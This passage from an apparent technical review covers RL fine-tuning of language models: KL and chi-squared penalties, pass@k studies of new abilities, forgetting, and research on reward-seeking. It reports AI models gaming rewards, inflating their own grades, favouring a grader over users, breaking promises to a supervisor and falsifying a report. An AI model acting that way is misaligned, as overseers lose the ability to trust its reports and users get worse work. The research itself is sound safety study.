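They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a policy that started from the same model played the teacher. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, and they trained the teacher with PPO to raise the total score. The whole conversation lasted 256 tokens.

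Ordinary KL penalties were hard to tune because they either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once it found a high-scoring strategy. So the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the KL came from establishing this pattern. After a few empty replies, a text predictor assigns a high probability to another, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL.

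With 10 nats, the teacher was less consistently silent. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy adopt a behaviour that the starting model shows in roughly one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from real human behaviour than from the starting model that imitated it.

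This is good evidence that a policy can use some KL divergence to start a simple pattern and then follow it with little more. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as high a proportion of silent turns, so a low KL per token is not reassuring. But the reward was crude, since it gave half marks for silence. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's claim about new situations, because nothing about the conversation was unprecedented.

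*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes measuring distance from the idealised cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which under their assumptions never gives an action more probability than the person would. A smaller starting probability for an action always increases the KL divergence, so any limit measured from the cautious imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. The limit therefore rules out anything the person would never do, but acts that the person would do once in a million times could still become much more common.

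### Penalising rare acts more heavily

A different measure of distance could deal with the rare acts that KL tolerates. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = (average over the policy's answers) π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an answer that has become 10,000 times as likely enters the average as 9.2 instead of 10,000.

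| Change to the policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Choosing at random from the top 1% of answers | 4.6 | 99 |
| Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Making the rare behaviour common enough to appear in 1% of answers is a smaller change than choosing the better of two answers when measured by KL divergence, but about 300 times as large when measured by chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tailed policy that raised the frequency of one-in-a-trillion scores to one in a thousand had a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the starting model, but its chi-squared divergence would be about a million.

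Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy "correlated" if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the starting model's. Their main theorem gives a condition under which this can't happen.

Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward and T its gain in true reward. The proxy equals r times the true reward, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the starting model to the policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². So

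G ≤ r × T + √((1 − r²) × χ²)

and therefore

T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The policy can't be worse than the starting model if G is at least √((1 − r²) × χ²). Unlike the result for light tails, this doesn't require error and quality to be independent. But the condition quickly gets harder to meet as selection gets stronger. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, choosing the better of two answers is guaranteed to help when r is above about 0.21, while choosing from the top 1% is guaranteed to help only when r is above about 0.96. Stronger selection may still help with a weaker proxy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

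Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Using either penalty made a much larger difference than the choice between them. The gap of 0.13 between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for text. The researchers also chose the best penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

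Their other tests give stronger evidence for changing what the penalty compares. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reached worked much better than penalising differences in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent when a model gives a single answer, but the difference could matter for agents that take many steps.

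Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. On the same scale, the policy's gain under that reward is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

The policy maximises this quantity. The G² inside the root removes the part of the change that the proxy accounts for, leaving only the part that could count against the policy under an unknown reward. This lower limit on T becomes positive at the same point as the earlier one but is tighter elsewhere.

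In their tests, which included a language model, these policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly by design, because the training maximised worst-case reward. Both methods also depend on a network that estimates how much more often the policy does a given thing than the starting model did. Training that network more thoroughly made even the older method more robust, so part of the difficulty is measuring chi-squared. The developer must also choose r, though careful human ratings of the starting model's answers could provide an estimate.

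### Measuring errors in the tails

Researchers could find out which of these problems a real reward model has by measuring its errors as well as its scores. They would generate a million answers with the starting model, score them all with the reward model, and ask experts who haven't seen the scores to rate random samples from the whole set, the top 1% and the top hundred.

If quality kept rising up to the highest scores, the reward model's errors would be harmless over that range. If scores climbed while quality returned to the starting model's average, heavy-tailed errors would be a likely explanation, though dependence between error and quality can have the same effect. If quality fell below that average, the errors would be favouring bad answers, and changing the KL penalty would affect only how far the policy moved towards them.

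A policy allowed to move 20 nats from the starting model can adopt behaviour that the starting model shows about once in 500 million answers, which a million samples would probably miss. To study behaviour this rare, researchers could train policies hard against the reward model, have experts rate their answers, and calculate how probable each kind of answer was under the starting model. They would need to group answers that make the same mistake, because any exact wording is far rarer than the mistake itself. Under light tails, errors would grow at most in proportion to the number of nats needed to reach them. If they grew ever faster than that, a KL limit would not contain them, and the developer would need to cap the reward or use a penalty such as chi-squared.

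Rare harm needs a separate test because it may not show up in an average. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million answers, researchers need about three million trials without seeing it. Those trials should include situations that arose after the starting model's training data ended, because a model that imitates people has the least evidence of what they would do there.

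## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among existing ones

KL divergence measures how far training has moved a policy, but not whether the policy can now do anything that the starting model couldn't. The exponential formula only reweights answers to which the starting model already gives some probability, but those include correct proofs that it wouldn't write in a billion attempts. If training made the model write such a proof in half its attempts, most people would call that a new ability, even though training had only reweighted existing answers. In practice, the question is whether a trained model solves problems that its starting model couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts. Training can also make a model forget other skills or leave it with fewer ways to solve a problem, and imitation and reinforcement learning may differ in both effects.

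Nearly all the recent experiments use a program to check a model's answers and reward those that pass. These checks are wrong less often than a model of human preferences, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. One was a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. The other task was to follow directions through city streets, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

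The starting model was an 11-billion-parameter Llama with some imitation training. It then received either more imitation training or PPO, with the same amount of computation. In the PPO runs, a program scored each answer for correctness and returned the score to the model so that it could try again.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
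| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions in text, accuracy per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions with pictures, accuracy per step | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

An accuracy of 1.3% is worse than guessing, so the imitation-trained model was probably still giving compass directions. The experiment shows that imitating narrow data can ingrain a habit that the prompt no longer overrides. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answers. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round.

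Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the pretrained model, every run failed because the answers rambled too much for the program to reward them. Reinforcement learning couldn't fix a model that had already had too much imitation training either.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that whether imitation generalises depends on how long the training lasts, what the model imitates and how capable it is. They fine-tuned a pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 maths solutions. A larger Qwen3 model had written the solutions with long passages of reasoning, and a program had confirmed the final answers. After one pass through the data, the model was better at maths but had improved little elsewhere, and on some tests it was worse. After eight passes, it was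 also better at coding and science, which weren't in the training data. Scores on several tests fell before they rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise.

The choice of demonstrations mattered just as much:

| Demonstrations | Competition maths | Coding | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths solutions with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
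| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The last row is striking because Countdown is much like the card game on which imitation had failed to generalise. The long solutions show the writer checking steps and abandoning bad ideas, which are useful habits in other subjects. Smaller models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its methods. Imitating long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

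These experiments included no matching reinforcement learning runs, so they don't show that imitation generalises as well as reinforcement learning does. The demonstrations also came from a strong reasoning model rather than from people, who rarely write down their false starts. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee generalisation either. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy from a correctness reward but fell back on a brittle one when the problems became harder and less familiar.

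### Counting attempts

A more direct test of new ability gives both models many attempts. The measure pass@k is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256.

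Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 across the two problems has risen from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, coding and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and rewards for correct answers. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on held-out maths problems:

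| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at a 30-problem maths competition, the pretrained model solved 23 problems. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution in five of six clear cases, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its success.

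They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. The evidence that it also reduces the range of problems the model can solve is less consistent. On an easier test, MATH500, all six algorithms they compared gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the pretrained model's 96.2%, and the score fell below that only after longer training. In Verma's more recent test of a 14-billion-parameter model, also trained with a correctness reward, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

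Imitation did better on this measure. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The imitating model's pass@k was well above the pretrained model's at every k. However, it relied on solutions from a model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Still, imitation may be the better way to add abilities when a developer has access to a stronger model.

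### Building solutions from parts

Standard methods have trouble with the hardest problems because they learn only from differences in reward. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, every reward equals the group's average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions, and then used GRPO with a correctness reward. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the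 models imitated a few demonstrations first, the result is better evidence for combining the two methods than for reinforcement learning alone.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that earlier work found prolonged training with correctness rewards can widen the range of problems a model solves in subjects where the pretrained model does poorly. It also reports that hard problems add little to the average score but do the most to extend the model's range.

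Reweighting can produce an apparently new ability when a solution has many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model already gets each one right 10% of the time. The whole solution appears once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to see in practice. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the whole solution 35% of the time.

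Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this idea with two operations on strings of five digits. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Problems combined two to four operations, and the reward required every step to be correct. Qu first trained small models by imitation, varying whether they had seen each operation alone and how many combinations they had seen, and then used GRPO. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

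| Imitation training | pass@1 before and after GRPO | pass@64 before and after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both operations, no combinations | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
| One operation, 300 combinations | 0.3%, 17.2% | 3.3%, 37.6% |

The model in the first row could perform both operations perfectly, but it never combined them in training, so there was nothing to reward. When the model had 100 combinations to start from, reinforcement learning more than doubled the number of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

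A third model, Gemma, had learned both operations but no combinations of them, and it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. GRPO still raised its average pass@1 to 48%. Qu checked the logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before GRPO, which was apparently enough. A score of zero in 64 attempts is therefore weak evidence that an ability is out of reach. These were tiny models on an artificial task, but the two main results on maths need not conflict. Training may mostly make a model more reliable where it can already find solutions, and add abilities where it has the component skills and occasionally succeeds.

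Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which tokens in an answer account for the gain from reinforcement learning. Training with a correctness reward had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on competition maths from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the pretrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-choice token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%.

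The pretrained model could therefore do most of the reasoning once something else had made a few decisions, but it couldn't make those decisions reliably alone. Using its own first choice at the same places gave only 14.7%, and a sampling method that strengthened its existing preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that training with correctness rewards changes which answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. These results can fairly be called "selection", but selecting is itself a skill that the pretrained model lacked.

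### What training makes a model forget

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning damaged a model's existing skills less than imitation did. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, the old ones stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but declined with imitation, most sharply after training on maths.

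The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. For the language models it explained 71%, which leaves room for other causes.

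The digit task shows why training methods that reach the same accuracy can move a model by different amounts. Suppose the network is shown a 4, for which any even digit counts as correct, and answers "4" 30% of the time, "8" 9% of the time, "0" 1% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The nearest policy that is always correct scales up the even answers in proportion, to 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats. A demonstrator might instead label every even digit "0". A policy that imitated those labels perfectly would be no more accurate, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

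Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest policy that always passes. They also calculated the labels that lead to the nearest correct policy for the digit task. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation itself did not cause the forgetting. Nobody has shown how to write equivalent demonstrations for a language model.

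*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how correct demonstrations can cause errors. A teacher may prefer "four" to "4", although both are right. In the paper's simple classifier, imitating that preference also shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task, while training with a reward that ignores style does not.

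Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with a correctness reward. They attribute this to training on the model's own current answers, known as on-policy training. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. Imitating correct answers that the model had written before training still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that rewarding the model's own correct answers, without penalising its wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

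The case against imitation weakened in November 2026. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier comparisons often used training settings chosen only to maximise performance on the new task. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved about 9 points on the old ones. When they revisited the setup where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, imitation with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

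Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but the model then learned too little. Smaller batches may explain the difference, since they allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared imitation with an on-policy form of imitation rather than with reinforcement learning, and they didn't repeat the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which already covered dozens of settings. Their result still fits that paper's main finding, because smaller updates probably also keep a model closer to its starting point. Reinforcement learning seems to keep the model close without the careful tuning that imitation needs.

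### Fewer ways to solve a problem

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared imitation with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The models trained with RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies against a learned judge, and one of them opened nearly every story with the same line.

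Correctness rewards reduce variety as well, even when they favour no correct method over another. Suppose that a model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time and by a rarer one 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. If it has a separate adjustable score for each kind of answer, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those scores, the average reinforcement learning step changes each score in proportion to

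π(y) × (r(y) − average r)

Both methods earn the same reward, but the common one has a larger π(y), so its score rises faster. Following these steps gives:

| Accuracy | Rarer method's share of correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 25% (start) | 20% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 2% |

Under the theorem in *RL's Razor*, that share would stay at 20%, because the proof models training as repeated exact reweighting. Ordinary gradient steps don't preserve the proportions, even in this simple case. In a real network, different answers depend on the same weights, so the proportions could drift faster or slower.

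Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers much less varied. In the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected, the pretrained model used an average of 15.6 different openings in 16 answers to a problem, compared with 3.2 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy doesn't require this much uniformity. The combination that borrowed 4% of its tokens was nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

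Losing variety may eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models for a long time on correctness rewards, using five common recipes. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They argue that training concentrates probability on one strategy, while good performance on varied problems needs several. Their proof relies on strong assumptions about training, and they expect some runs to avoid collapse.

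Two of the five recipes penalised distance from the starting model, and these also collapsed. The exponential formula shows why a fixed penalty may not be enough. Suppose two methods start out equally common, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, the optimal policy uses the better method about 22,000 times as often as the other, since exp(0.1/0.01) ≈ 22,000. Huang and colleagues got better results by prompting the model with several methods for each problem and balancing how quickly it learned them.

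### Staying close while exploiting a faulty reward

A model that forgets little and stays near its starting point can still learn the wrong thing. The theorem in *RL's Razor* holds for any pass-or-fail reward, including one that passes bad answers. Suppose that 4% of a starting model's answers are correct, another 16% are wrong but fool the grader, and the grader rejects the rest. The nearest policy that always passes scales up both kinds of passing answer by a factor of five:

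| | Starting model | Nearest policy that always passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4% | 20% |
| Wrong, but fools the grader | 16% | 80% |
| Rejected | 80% | 0% |

The KL divergence from the starting model is log 5, or 1.6 nats. For a policy that gave only the correct answers, in their original proportions, it would be log 25, or 3.2 nats. Good demonstrations could therefore move the model twice as far as the faulty reward does and leave it much more accurate. Ordinary gradient steps would probably make the faulty reward's outcome even worse, because they favour the more common passing answers.

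A developer might not notice the problem, because the grader's score would reach 100%, the true success rate would also rise, and unrelated skills would barely decline. A small KL divergence and little forgetting show that training barely changed the rest of the model, but they don't show that it rewarded the right behaviour.

Some exploits may never appear among the samples, so reinforcement learning would not discover them, which offers some protection. But Qu's experiments suggest that a model may learn to combine actions it had almost never combined before, and the mechanism does not restrict this to combinations that people would want.

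### Separating new ability from selection

Researchers could settle more of the disagreement by repeating Qu's experiment on a large current model. They would invent tasks with unfamiliar rules, so that the solutions couldn't be in the training data, and use a program to check every step. Before any reinforcement learning, they would test the model on each component skill and give it 100,000 attempts at each of several hundred complete problems. If it never solved a problem, they could be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem was below about 3 in 100,000. This test would be far stricter than pass@256. Yue and colleagues' longest run sampled each training problem about 230 times, so 256 attempts roughly match the number made at each problem during training.

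The researchers would then train three copies of the model. One would get a long reinforcement learning run. Another would imitate only correct answers the starting model had already written, which is selection without further exploration. The third would imitate correct solutions from people or a stronger model. All three would attempt new problems of the kinds the starting model had never solved.

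If the reinforcement learning copy solved many of these and the selection copy didn't, reinforcement learning would have added an ability that the starting model's own answers couldn't supply. If the two did equally well, selection alone could explain the gain. The third copy would show whether demonstrations could have taught the same ability with fewer resources.

To find out what this means for RLHF, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of solutions, using the program only for measurement. The gap between the reward model's scores and the program's results would show how many of the language model's new skills help it solve problems rather than just make its solutions look right.

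## Whether rewarded models learn to pursue the reward itself

A model that has learned to make its answers look right may have picked up habits that score well, such as writing at length and sounding sure. Or it may work out what its grader is likely to reward and then do that. These two kinds of model would behave alike as long as the grader stayed the same. If they found out that the grader had started marking down long answers, the model with the habits would keep writing them, while the other would switch to short ones.

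*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which requires no concept of a reward or even of a coin.

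A model that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty has no reason to stay honest when nobody is grading. It may still pass every honesty test that it recognises as a test.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, by default, learn to care mainly about reward. In the update formula, (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x), the reward r only scales a change to the weights. The network doesn't take r as an input when it produces an answer. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, and that computation need not refer to reward.

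*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI that has learned a rule to grab rubbish whenever it recognises some near the centre of its view. If developers reward the AI for collecting rubbish, training strengthens this rule. That doesn't mean the AI would try to seize the device that issues its rewards, because training has never reinforced anything like that. Turner adds that if an agent could foresee that seizing the device would change its goals, it would have a reason to leave the device alone.

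The distinction also makes some alarming behaviour harder to interpret, such as *wireheading*, where a model takes control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models whose own grades determined their reward inflated those grades. Although this resembles the pursuit of reward, training could strengthen a habit of giving high marks even in a model that had no concept of reward, because that habit earns more reward than honest marking.

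### Why thinking about the grader might win

Unlike Turner's rubbish collector, a language model already has the concept of reward, because its pretraining text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and accounts of how labs train their models. If the model sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and this leads to a better score, training will reinforce that reasoning. Turner's account allows for this, so the disagreement is mostly about how often such reasoning appears and how strongly training reinforces it compared with simpler habits.

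*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that, in each kind of task, the model succeeds 10% of the time through a habit specific to that task and 0.1% of the time by guessing what the grader checks, and fails otherwise. Each habit has its own adjustable score, but grader-guessing has a single score that every kind of task adjusts. At the start, training raises a habit's score at a rate proportional to 10%, and the score for grader-guessing at a rate proportional to 0.1% times the number of kinds of task. Following these steps until the model succeeds 99% of the time gives:

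| Kinds of task | Share of successes that come from guessing the grader |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The break-even point is 100 kinds of task, the ratio of 10% to 0.1%. If grader-guessing started out half as common, the break-even point would be 200. *Physics of RL* similarly finds that enough diversity can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

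The calculation assumes that learning to guess the grader in one task carries over fully to all the others. It also leaves out strategies that work on every task, such as trying to do what the user asked. With an accurate grader, that strategy would score as well as grader-guessing, and it probably starts out far more common. Grader-guessing has an advantage only when the grader makes mistakes the model can predict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

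Models do at least reason about their graders. OpenAI studied "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight from outside the story of the task, and found elaborate examples by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. This reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model may recognise that dangerous instructions are a test but conclude that the test rewards following them, when it actually rewards refusing.

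### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In one example from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in its training, answered 4.

The researchers chose such examples by hand, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable too, because a capable model may suspect a trick. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and wrote its code in the style the user wanted.

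The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model expanded each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. The documents described these preferences but never how an AI responded, so the models being trained had no behaviour to imitate.

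They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. For a feature f, such as using comprehensions, the grader gap is

(rate of f when the grader rewards f and users want the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite and users want f)

If one copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored the documents or gave both parties equal weight, and negative for one that gave users more weight.

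The conflict between the parties is essential. In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's favourite style because it inferred that users liked it too.

### The o3 training run

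Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. They tested each pair on three matters of coding style, in both directions, which required 36 further-trained models per version. They averaged the gaps over 14 sets of coding tasks, using log-odds so that a rise from 90% to 99% counted as much as one from 50% to 92%.

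The gap in the grader's favour trended upward over the run against all three opponents, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on two other sets of tasks, one of which was a collection of realistic programming exercises.

They then tested whether honesty depended on the same beliefs. Before starting a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it needed that tool to finish. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The models broke their promise at these rates:

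| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour, since it had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise nine times in ten, even though the same documents portrayed OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished at any cost. In another test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The two beliefs again led to a small difference in behaviour for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

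### Checks on the method and criticism of it

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version served. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

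They also tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model absorbed its training less deeply, which fits the smaller rise. But the rise may also have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company.

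One reader suggested that safety training, which was missing, could have tipped the o3 results towards OpenAI's leadership, and that a policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to take seriously. The missing safety training limits the conclusion, but the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, already favoured the grader by 33 points. The odd policies can't easily explain the upward trend, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents.

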